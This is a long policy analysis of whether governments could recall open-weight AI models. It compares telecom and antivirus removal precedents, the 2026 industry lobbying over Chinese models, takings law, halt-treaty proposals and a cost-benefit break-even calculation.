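The American programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from telephone networks has the best cost records. Under a law Congress passed in March 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required carriers that receive federal subsidies to remove, replace and dispose of both companies' equipment. Most were small rural carriers that had bought the equipment because it was cheap.

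The early estimates were much too low. In September 2020 the FCC reported that carriers expected to spend about $1.8 billion, and that December Congress provided $1.9 billion. Carriers then applied for $5.6 billion, and in July 2022 the FCC approved claims of $4.98 billion, about 2.7 times the first estimate. The total grew partly because Congress had opened the fund to carriers with up to 10 million customers instead of 2 million. Prices also rose during the pandemic, and many carriers worked out their costs in detail only when they applied.

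The fund could therefore pay only about 40 cents for each dollar of approved costs. Carriers had one year from their first payment to finish, but many could not order new equipment without knowing who would pay for the rest. In 2024 the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned Congress that some carriers might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress supplied the missing $3.08 billion that December. By then the FCC had granted many extensions, and carriers were still removing equipment in 2025, five years after the law passed.

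The work was expensive because it was physical. Carriers had about 24,000 pieces of equipment at some 8,400 sites, and the approved costs averaged almost $600,000 a site. Crews had to climb towers, and carriers often had to run the old and new networks side by side so that customers could still make calls. Changing a model on a server requires no such physical work. The pocket translators that owners have to post back are more comparable, because that cost also depends on how many devices people have to handle.

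Britain gave its carriers longer, telling them in July 2020 to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. BT, the largest, said the restrictions would cost it about £500 million. Over seven years, a carrier can replace much of the equipment on its normal schedule, so the ban adds only the cost of replacing the rest early. BT still missed an earlier deadline, at the end of 2023, for removing Huawei equipment from the core of its network, the central systems that route calls and data.

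Governments could enforce these orders fairly easily. A radio on a tower is hard to hide, its owner has an invoice for it, and the American carriers had to certify that they had finished before they could close their claims. Someone who has destroyed a radio also can't download another, as they could after deleting an open-weight model.

### Kaspersky antivirus software

The American government has acted against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, in two different ways. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop using its products, because antivirus software can read almost any file on a computer and Russian law might require the company to help Russian intelligence. Agencies had 30 days to find the software, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to begin removing it. The 2018 act behind the DeepSeek order grew out of this directive, according to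 Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.

Most agencies complied with the first stage. A DHS official told Congress that November that 96 of 102 agencies had reported back and that about 15 percent had found Kaspersky products. Some of the other six were very small and needed help with the search. DHS made the task easier by limiting the directive to products sold under Kaspersky's brand, which left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

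Congress closed that gap with a law that took effect in October 2018 and banned anything Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". In May 2018 The Daily Beast reported that officials were struggling to find the company's code in routers, firewalls and other equipment from American suppliers, and that some expected the work to take much longer than the law allowed. The DeepSeek order's wording on third-party products creates the same difficulty, and an altered model is harder to recognise than code that a supplier has licensed under contract.

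In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the ban to the whole country, using its powers over technology from foreign adversaries. Kaspersky had to stop selling to new American customers on 20 July and stop sending updates on 29 September, a little over three months after the announcement. The order let people keep using the software, but relied on it soon becoming useless without the constant updates that antivirus software needs to recognise new threats.

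Kaspersky, which had about a million American customers, arranged a substitute for its home users. In September 2024 it used its own update system to remove its banned software from many of their computers and install UltraAV, another company's product. Some said they had neither expected nor agreed to the change, but it was quick and customers did not have to do anything. The developer of an open-weight model has no such update system for reaching the people who use it.

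Businesses were slower to stop using the software. Bitsight, which rates organisations' security, looked for traffic between their networks and Kaspersky's servers. It found that about 40 percent of the American organisations that had used the software before the ban still appeared to be using it afterwards. This was legal, and some may only have had a forgotten copy on an old machine. The figure still suggests that a supply ban leaves a large minority of copies in place for some time, even when the product is losing its value.

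### Where the comparison with weights fails

The table compares the time each measure allowed, the outcome and the means of checking.

| Case | Time allowed | Known cost | Known result | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2026 | None, unless an agency sought an exception | No figure | No figure | Agency searches and contractors' reports |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | None | No figure | Both models off at once | Anthropic's own servers |
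| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | None | Small repairs to software | Copies remained available | Search of distribution sites |
| Alibaba, 2027 | Until 30 June 2027 for indirect purchases | Not yet known | Not yet known | Contractors' records |
| Huawei and ZTE, from 2020 | One year from first payment, then extensions | $4.98 billion | Unfinished in 2025 | Site visits and invoices |
| Kaspersky in agencies, 2017 | 90 days to begin removal | No total | 96 of 102 agencies had reported by November | Scans for branded software |
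| Kaspersky nationwide, 2024 | About 100 days until updates ended | No total | About 40 percent of earlier business users remained | Traffic to Kaspersky's servers |

In nearly every case, products sold under the supplier's own name were much easier to find than technology inside somebody else's product. This should hold for open-weight models too, probably more strongly, because a company can rename, compress and retrain a model without telling anyone. Governments also have reason to distrust early cost estimates, since the Huawei budget was too small even though carriers knew what they owned and could ask suppliers for a price.

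The Huawei figures are nevertheless a poor basis for estimating the cost of a model recall. Most companies could replace a model on a server for far less than refitting a single radio site would cost, if a permitted substitute existed. Multiplying the FCC's costs by the number of products that contain open-weight models would give an enormous total that is useless as an estimate.

The older cases probably overstate how well users would comply with a recall of open-weight models. Each order that worked well depended on conditions that don't hold for copies of model weights. Anthropic could turn off its own servers. Kaspersky could reach its customers' computers, and its software got worse every day without updates. Carriers wanted the government's money and could not hide a tower. A self-hosted model needs no connection to its developer, and on many tasks it remains nearly as useful after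 several years. Its owner can also delete it for an inspection and restore it from a backup the same day.

All of these measures also left competing products on sale. Agencies that gave up Kaspersky bought antivirus software from other companies, and carriers that removed Huawei's radios bought Ericsson's or Nokia's. A recall of DeepSeek alone would also leave alternatives, but a recall of every capable open-weight model would leave some users without a replacement, and they would have the strongest reason to keep a copy.

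## Who would resist a recall, and by what means?

Companies that depend on open-weight models would probably try to stop a recall before it became law. They organised quickly in July 2026, when the US government appeared to be considering limits on Chinese models. That dispute is the best evidence of who would resist a recall, although nobody in it had proposed deleting every capable open-weight model.

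### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It beat the leading American models on some coding tests and cost less, though Moonshot acknowledged that it did not match them overall. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had tried to restrict such models several times in 2025. The Commerce Department, for example, had circulated draft rules that used its supply-chain powers against them. Other officials, who feared that restrictions would stifle innovation, had blocked every attempt, but some of these opponents had since left the government.

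A White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation", but companies took the threat seriously enough to act. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 American startups, wrote to President Trump and two senior officials. The group asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

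Larger companies followed on 24 July with a public letter. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signers, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. Constantin (2026) noted that day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that the three leading American developers of closed models had not signed.

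OpenAI soon changed its mind and signed. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signers on 24 July, including OpenAI, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says that OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 77 signers in late July, Willison counted 235 by 2 August, and EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reported more than 270 a day later. Microsoft has since closed the list, and Anthropic never signed.

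The count overstates the number of independent signers. A commentary published on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, notes that one of the first 25 signers, the American Innovators Network, is a lobby group that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator helped found in 2025. Both investors also signed under their own names, and Y Combinator had signed the startups' letter two days earlier.

The signers argued that open weights let organisations use cheap, specialised models for routine work and keep expensive ones for hard problems. They said customers could also control their own data and avoid depending on one provider. They accepted that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that attackers can breach closed models too. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature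 restrictions" and to address unlawful distillation through targeted laws.

Some evidence already weighed against the security case for a quick ban. On 23 July the British and American government testing institutes reported that the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 were well below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. That week the administration settled on defending open-weight models in general and accusing Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic.

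### How many companies would a ban kill?

Harry Godfrey, the Little Tech Association's executive director, told Bloomberg Television that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, predicted that hundreds would "instantly die" and that the rest would have to pay Anthropic. Both were making forecasts, and both spoke for companies with a stake in the outcome.

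The forecast is plausible only for some companies. Kimi K3 cost roughly 40 percent less than leading American models at its release, so a startup that spends a tenth of its revenue on it would spend about a sixth after switching to one of those models. That could wipe out a small profit, but few companies would close overnight. In the summer of 2025, however, open models cost on average 87 percent less than closed ones. With that gap, a startup's bill would rise from a tenth of its revenue to more than three quarters, and it would have to raise its prices, find a cheaper model or close.

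Godfrey's full quotation, in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), refers to companies that use open models from all over the world. Under a ban on Chinese models alone, those companies could have kept their models from Mistral, Nvidia and Google. The warning therefore fits a recall of all capable open-weight models better than the measure Washington was reportedly considering.

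Opponents of Chinese models also cite high adoption figures. Cotton (2026), the Republican chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, cited an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models. The figure probably comes from a remark by Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who later explained that it applied only to the minority of startups that use open models. On that reading, the share of all startups would be closer to a fifth.

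### The accusation against the closed laboratories

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An unnamed source told Axios that these companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights. The article is good evidence of lobbying about the risks, but its claim of repeated proposals for a ban rests on a single anonymous source.

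Anthropic denied the accusation on 27 July in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would protect American AI companies from competition, but that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic instead wanted tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

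Amodei agreed with the letter on competition and customers' control but not on defence. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but defending against that weapon would take years.

*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) replied that Anthropic's other proposals would forbid everything that makes open models good. A universal test would be harder on open-weight developers. A company can monitor a hosted model and correct it later, so a regulator might approve it and reject an equally capable model whose weights would become public. This difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk, so it does not show that Anthropic's motive is commercial. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, however, because it sells hosted models and would gain customers if cheaper models disappeared.

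The companies that signed had their own interests. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that open models bring customers to Nvidia while the largest laboratories are trying to depend less on its chips. Replit, which sells a coding service, uses other developers' models and welcomed the pressure on prices. OpenAI may have feared that a ban would encourage the government to decide which models any company could offer. A few weeks earlier, an order had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 offline.

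### Beijing's response

China's commerce ministry used the startups' letter in its own defence. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it rejected the accusations of distillation, said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and cited the nearly 200 startups as evidence that American industry opposed sanctions. It promised "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests. In August the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called the letter a vote of confidence in Chinese open-source AI in *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026). This stretched the letter's meaning, because the startups had written about their own costs and competitors.

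The ministry protested again on 20 October, after the order against DeepSeek. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), it called the order discriminatory and demanded its withdrawal. It did not announce a specific reprisal, but the threat of one is credible because China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States. China could do more harm to a recall by declining to take part, because people elsewhere could download the weights again as long as Chinese sites offered them.

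### New releases and existing copies

The industry letter is evidence that its signers oppose limits on open weights in general, and most of its arguments concern what developers may release in future. It doesn't mention China or the deletion of models already in use, so the signers' opposition to a recall has to be inferred from their interests.

The startups' letter addresses something closer to a recall, because a ban on using Chinese models would have forced some signers to take working models out of their products. They would probably fight a recall of one country's models. Their reaction to a recall of all capable open-weight models on safety grounds is harder to predict. They would lose more, but a government that took such a step would presumably have stronger evidence of danger than anyone had in July. The signers of the industry letter ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated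 harms", so some of them might accept a recall after a serious incident.

Developers and users would also have different priorities. A developer such as Mistral earns little from a two-year-old model, so a ban on releasing its next one would hurt it more than a recall. A hospital supplier that has fine-tuned and certified the old model would be hurt more by the recall. Many developers and hosting companies signed the industry letter, so it is probably better evidence of resistance to release limits than of resistance from users who would have to delete a model.

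### What each group would lose

| Group | Main loss | Main source of power | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | Cheap models they can alter | Investors and publicity | Nearly 200 opposed a broad ban |
| Chip makers | Customers beyond the largest laboratories | Money and access to officials | Nvidia, AMD and Intel signed |
| Cloud and hosting firms | Fees for running open models | Money, and a role in enforcement | Microsoft, Amazon and Fireworks signed |
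| Device makers | Features in products already sold | Control of software updates | Dell and Lenovo signed, Apple did not |
| Distribution sites | Much of their traffic | Control of the main download pages | Hugging Face and GitHub signed |
| Foreign governments | Models they can run without permission | Refusal to take part, and trade reprisals | China threatened reprisals |
| Universities | Models they can study and change | Expert testimony | No university signed |
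| Individual users | Private tools that work offline | Copies that nobody else can see | No organised part |

Cloud companies may have more influence than their signatures suggest, because a government would need their help to find forbidden models on rented servers. They could resist legally by reading the recall order narrowly or asking for a court order for each request. Device makers are in a similar position, since nobody else can easily remove a model from a phone or a car. Apple has less reason to object, because a recall of open weights would not affect its own closed models.

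Governments without a leading AI company would resist a recall because open weights protect them from a foreign supplier's decisions. They could also shelter companies that left a country imposing a recall. Even the US government would have to deal with its own dependence on these models. A federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to a Reuters story carried in ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

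Researchers have little money to fight a recall, but they have some authority. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Lawyers and other professionals with confidential files could make a similar case. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models. These groups would probably accept a recall more readily if it exempted them.

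The coalition against a recall would change with the recall's scope. If a government recalled only Chinese models, American developers of open models would gain customers. One of them, Reflection AI, was among the first 25 signers. It released its first open-weight model in October, and Nvidia has invested about $800 million in it (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). If the recall covered all capable open-weight models, OpenAI and Google would gain customers for their hosted services. If it covered all general-purpose models, both companies would lose their main AI products and probably become the recall's most powerful opponents.

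### Likely supporters

Many security officials and their allies in Congress would support removing Chinese models, but not open-weight models in general. In a letter to the commerce secretary on 29 July, Senator Cotton asked for a ban on the use of Chinese models by all government contractors. Cotton warned of hidden backdoors, but also called for more American open models to compete with the Chinese ones. The senator would therefore probably oppose a recall that covered both American and Chinese models.

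In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei equipment. The comparison could support removing the models before more products depend on them, but the report's recommendations begin with building an American alternative and finding out which models are running. None of the recommendations' headings calls for a general ban.

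Safety campaigners have a reason to support the wider recall. Groups such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and people could keep improving released weights during a halt. But their main demand concerns new training, so they might not all want to delete an old transcription model. In late July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, and Anthropic joined their petition. The petition shows support for slowing development but is little evidence of support for a recall.

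Sellers of hosted models would gain revenue from a recall of open-weight models, and consultants would earn fees for finding and replacing the recalled models. Their support could help a government pass the measure but would also strengthen the suspicion that the government was protecting large companies.

### Why the losers organise first

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with much at stake often beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. When lobbying succeeds, everyone with the same interest benefits, including those who did nothing. It pays to act alone only if

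chance of changing the outcome × own gain > cost of acting

Suppose a recall would cost a company $1 billion. Lobbying that reduced the chance of a recall by one percentage point would save the company $10 million on average. Suppose the recall would also make the average citizen safer by an amount worth $1,000 to them. A letter that raised the chance of a recall by one in a million would be worth a tenth of a cent to the citizen who wrote it. The company would therefore be the one to hire a lobbyist, even if the citizens' combined gain were far larger than its loss.

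Groups with concentrated stakes tend to organize more easily than large groups with diffuse ones, and the events of July 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. Companies with large stakes published a letter eight days after Kimi K3 appeared, while individual users of open models and the general public played almost no part. The startups are harder to explain, since a group of 200 small companies should suffer from free riders. But signing a letter takes little effort, and investors such as Y Combinator own shares in many startups, which gives them a concentrated interest in a widely shared problem.

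The closed laboratories are an exception to Olson's account. OpenAI and Google would be among the few large winners from restrictions on open weights, so on his account they should have lobbied for them, but both signed against them. They may have calculated that a government with the power to ban Chinese models would next interfere with their own. They may also have said one thing in public and another in private, and a list of signatures wouldn't show it. The employees' petition is another exception, because more than 1,100 people asked for slower development, which could harm their own employers.

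The letters' effect is also unclear. The administration has not banned private use of Chinese models, but officials had blocked several proposals in 2025, before either letter was written, and the White House denied having seriously discussed a blanket ban. Better evidence of industry's influence came in November, when Reuters' sources described a plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The plan appealed partly because it would discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry.

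### Lobbying and exceptions

Large companies can follow a letter with direct access to politicians. Huang was scheduled to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, on the Tuesday after the letter appeared. Forlini reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a political fund supporting Trump in January 2026. Nothing connects the gift to open weights, but few startups could afford one of that size.

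Once a recall looked likely, many opponents would ask for exceptions instead of fighting the whole measure. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would remove Chinese models from federal systems, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Exceptions can protect people who have no substitute for a recalled model. But the best-connected opponents would stop fighting the recall once they were exempt, leaving small businesses to oppose it without them.

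Companies can also seek relief less visibly by lobbying to change a bill's definitions. Zhou reports that the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the Pentagon from using models "substantially derived" from those of ten Chinese companies, including models made by distillation. A company that had trained an American model on Qwen's output could exempt its product by getting one word deleted from the bill. Hardly anyone outside the industry would notice, whereas a campaign against the whole bill would attract attention and accusations of helping China.

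### Claims for compensation

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Owners would argue that an order to delete weights takes their property. They would have to persuade a court that the order was a taking rather than an ordinary regulation of something dangerous, for which governments seldom have to pay.

The closest American precedent concerns bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. A 2018 federal rule required owners to destroy or surrender them without payment. Owners and dealers sued for compensation and lost in 2021, in *McCutchen v. United States*. The court reasoned that owners had never had a secure right to keep the devices, because a much older law already banned private ownership of new machine guns. (The Supreme Court later struck down the rule for a different reason.) Someone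 who lawfully downloaded Qwen, with no such law in force, would have a better argument for compensation.

A freeze or a delisting would be harder to challenge. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed the government to ban the sale of lawfully acquired eagle feathers without compensating the traders who owned them, partly because they could still keep the feathers. A company that could keep running Whisper but not install it for new customers would be in much the same position. Similarly, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation when the state deprives people of their possessions, but lets the state regulate the use of those possessions in the general interest.

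Even a successful claim might bring little money. American courts normally award the market value of the property taken, not the owner's lost profits, and a file that anyone could download for free has a market value close to zero. The company with 100,000 pocket translators might recover the $80,000 it would cost to repeat its fine-tuning, but probably not the $3.5 million for shipping the devices both ways. Such suits would be a weak way to stop a recall, since they seek money and leave the order in force. But thousands of suits would make the cost of a recall uncertain and give legislators a reason to hesitate.

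Foreign companies can also seek arbitration if their country has an investment treaty with the government that issued the order. Huawei did so in 2022, under China's treaty with Sweden, over its exclusion from Swedish 5G networks. Moonshot could not do the same against the United States, because China and the United States have no investment treaty in force.

A government could reduce resistance by offering compensation before anyone sued. Australia bought back about 650,000 guns after it banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1996. Paying for each deleted copy would not work for model weights, because owners could make extra copies, claim for those and still keep one. The government would have to pay for documented expenses instead, such as engineers' time and postage. It would also learn from the documents who had been using the model, which would help enforcement but might deter companies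 with something to hide.

### Moving abroad or keeping the model

A company could also move the work to a country that had not joined the recall. This would be fairly easy for an online service. The transcription company could rent processors abroad and send the recordings there, unless the recall also banned buying services based on the model. A hospital could not easily do this, because it can't move its patients and may not be allowed to send their records overseas.

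After China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, some miners moved abroad and others continued in secret. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to about zero that July and was above a fifth again by September, while the American share rose to more than a third. Miners can disguise the internet addresses on which these estimates rely, so some had probably never stopped. Running an open-weight model on a laptop would be easier to hide than mining because it uses far less electricity.

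A business that considers only money would comply if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught were greater than the cost of switching. Replacing Whisper would cost the transcription service about $243,000 over three years. If inspectors had a 5 percent chance of finding the model, the penalty would have to exceed about $4.9 million. Most established companies would comply at a lower penalty, because they also worry about auditors, insurers and employees who might report them. Someone running a model at home has none of these worries and faces a much lower chance of inspection.

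The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would leave the models in circulation while making them harder for American researchers to examine. That is likely if only one country orders a recall. The argument would be weaker if most governments took part and distribution sites took down the models' pages, although existing copies would remain.

Some companies may begin hiding which models they use before any ban. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive said its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen. After congressional investigators had written to the company and officials had discussed making such use public, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it used only a limited number of Chinese ones. Airbnb may have changed its models in the intervening year, or only how it describes them.

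## When would a recall be worth its cost?

The most detailed proposal for halting advanced AI would let people keep using existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit AI training and track the specialised chips it needs.

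### Existing models under a halt

The draft treaty bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. It limits further training of models that predate the treaty to 10^23 FLOP, and any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had public weights. Scher and colleagues consider it "not feasible" to stop people using these models, but feasible to stop large modifications. Companies could also keep running hosted services such as the current ChatGPT.

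This is a very mild freeze because it allows new installations and ordinary fine-tuning. Training a model with 27 billion weights on 50 million tokens takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount that needs approval. The dictation company could keep training its models on the names of new drugs, but Cursor could not repeat the much larger training run behind Composer 2.

The limit on modifications may be too loose for its purpose. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored data centres. The researchers estimate that 16 of these chips can do 10^22 FLOP of training in about a week. Someone with $500,000 worth of hardware could therefore secretly exceed the 10^23 FLOP limit for old models within three months, whereas a banned run from scratch would take them two years.

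MIRI's *Summary* (2026) and the version Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference keep the same limits. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the plan, would permit the use of existing systems because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If catastrophically dangerous systems did exist, governments would have to monitor use as well as training. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design, or check that chips ran only approved models, but they would have to do so even at small clusters of chips. The paper warns that containment might be prohibitively difficult.

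These plans exempt existing models partly because the models seem safe enough and partly because a recall seems unworkable. If somebody released a much more dangerous model, the need for a recall would grow without the recall becoming any easier to carry out.

The proposals also differ on how long restrictions should last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that under most of them, restrictions would eventually end, because broad limits mean giving up the benefits of AI. MIRI's draft has no expiry date and might stay in force for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems. A US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

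### Are released models dangerous enough?

Someone who wants a recall has to show that some released models are dangerous, or are a good base for building dangerous ones. They also have to show that recalling those same models would reduce the danger even though copies survive, and that no cheaper measure would reduce it as much.

Someone could use Whisper to transcribe intercepted phone calls, but it can't plan a cyberattack or explain how to grow a virus, and it would be a poor base for a model that could. Most of the speech, translation and captioning models in the examples are similar.

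The case for a recall is stronger for large language models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an open-weight Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. Just Security reports that in a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

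Both results show that the models would help, but a model's ability matters more, because users can remove its safeguards anyway. Scientists made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002, so the important question is how much a model helps someone without those scientists' training. Government tests found that Kimi K3 was well behind other frontier models at hacking.

Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence, since models without safeguards were already circulating, but it is weak evidence about the more capable models released since. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 could do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. *The Closing Window* still treated existing systems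 as acceptable a year later. If even these supporters of a halt think current models are safe enough to leave in use, the case for recalling them now is weak. It would be much stronger if tests showed that a released model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

### What would a recall achieve if copies survived?

The usual objection is that only law-abiding users would comply. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers but not bad actors abroad, who would still download the weights. MacCarthy, who opposes a general ban on open models but wants to ban any that fail safety tests, replies that people make the same objection to gun control. Users need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and the law can regulate both.

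Of the comparisons MacCarthy mentions, child abuse images are better than guns, because the images, like model weights, are files that anyone can copy, whereas seizing a gun leaves one fewer in circulation. Banning the images has not eliminated them, but it keeps them off the main sites and makes them riskier to obtain.

A ban on commercial hosting would do more to prevent harms that require more computing power. The largest private cluster that MIRI's draft allows has 1.28 terabytes of chip memory, slightly too little for Kimi K3 even at 4 bits per weight. The owner could still run the model by compressing it further or by using ordinary memory, which is slower. But a gang would need a data centre to run thousands of copies probing companies for weaknesses around the clock, and so would a group trying to train a much stronger model from Kimi K3.

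A recall would do more against automated crime and further development than against someone seeking help with a single biological weapon, who might need only a few hundred answers and could wait for a slow machine. It would also become less effective as small models improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year.

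According to Just Security, the Commerce Department could use its supply-chain powers to stop American companies hosting Chinese models. MacCarthy sees foreign data centres as the main gap and hopes for cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and online scams. Without that cooperation, much of the hosting could move to China. Nobody has measured what share of the risk a recall would remove with or without it.

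### Cheaper measures

Testing before release costs very little by comparison. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust American testing programme, including regular tests of Chinese models. In a separate article, Just Security proposes that a model should have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the US market. The government could withdraw the model if later tests found a flaw.

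Since open-weight models trail the best models by some months, governments would probably see a dangerous ability in a hosted model first and have time to prepare. They would have to test open-weight models with the safeguards removed, because that is how a criminal would use them. The main weakness of such testing is that an American test could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights in China.

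Governments could also control the chips. Under MIRI's draft, owners of large clusters would keep their chips and could still run existing models in monitored data centres, so products would keep working. Inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips, which hampers training much more than it hampers running a finished model. These controls would make large training runs hard to hide.

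MIRI argues that this could work without every country's agreement if the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But existing controls have gaps. Just Security cites a White House official as saying that Moonshot obtained advanced chips directly and through data centres in Thailand. Chip controls on this scale would also do little about a dangerous model already running on a few machines.

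Testing and chip controls would both do more than a recall to prevent the development of more dangerous models, and would disrupt existing products less. A recall adds to these measures only when a dangerous model is already public. Even then, governments could start by having the model taken off the main sites and ending commercial hosting. Purging the remaining copies would be worth the much higher cost only if it removed a good deal of the remaining risk.

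### A break-even calculation

A recall pays for itself if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > cost of the recall

The break-even point is the cost of the recall divided by the loss. The inputs below are illustrative. Suppose 100,000 products contain a recalled model and each costs as much to change as the transcription service. The total over three years would be $2.4 billion if the recall covered one supplier's models and $24 billion if it covered all open-weight models. Suppose also that recalling all general-purpose models would cost $1 trillion.

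We assume a severe pandemic would cause a loss of $10 trillion, roughly the scale of common estimates of Covid-19's cost to the world economy. For human extinction, we assume a loss of $10 quadrillion, which values 8 billion lives at $1.25 million each and ignores future generations.

| Models recalled | Assumed cost | Break-even fall in probability, pandemic | Break-even fall in probability, extinction |
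|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier's | $2.4 billion | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 4.2 million |
| All open-weight | $24 billion | 1 in 420 | 1 in 420,000 |
| All general-purpose | $1 trillion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The fall in probability equals the original risk from the recalled models multiplied by the share of that risk the recall removes. Suppose a purge of all open-weight models removed 20 percent of the risk that they cause a pandemic. It would break even if that risk were 1.2 percent over the three years without the purge. If delisting and a hosting ban could already remove 15 percent of the risk at little cost, the purge would remove only another 5 percent, and the original risk would have to be 4.8 percent for the purge to break even.

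On these figures, a government could fairly easily justify recalling one supplier's models if tests showed they were dangerous. To justify recalling all general-purpose models by pandemic risk alone, it would have to believe the recall would lower the chance of a pandemic by ten percentage points in three years. That seems implausible for the models released so far.

The cost estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission study that estimated open science is worth €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU economy, and they suggest that open-weight models may bring similar benefits. If a recall destroyed benefits on that scale for three years, it would cost roughly ten times the $24 billion in the table, and the break-even point would rise to about 1 in 40. A longer recall would cost more but might also prevent more harm, so the calculation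 has to count costs and prevented harm over the same years.

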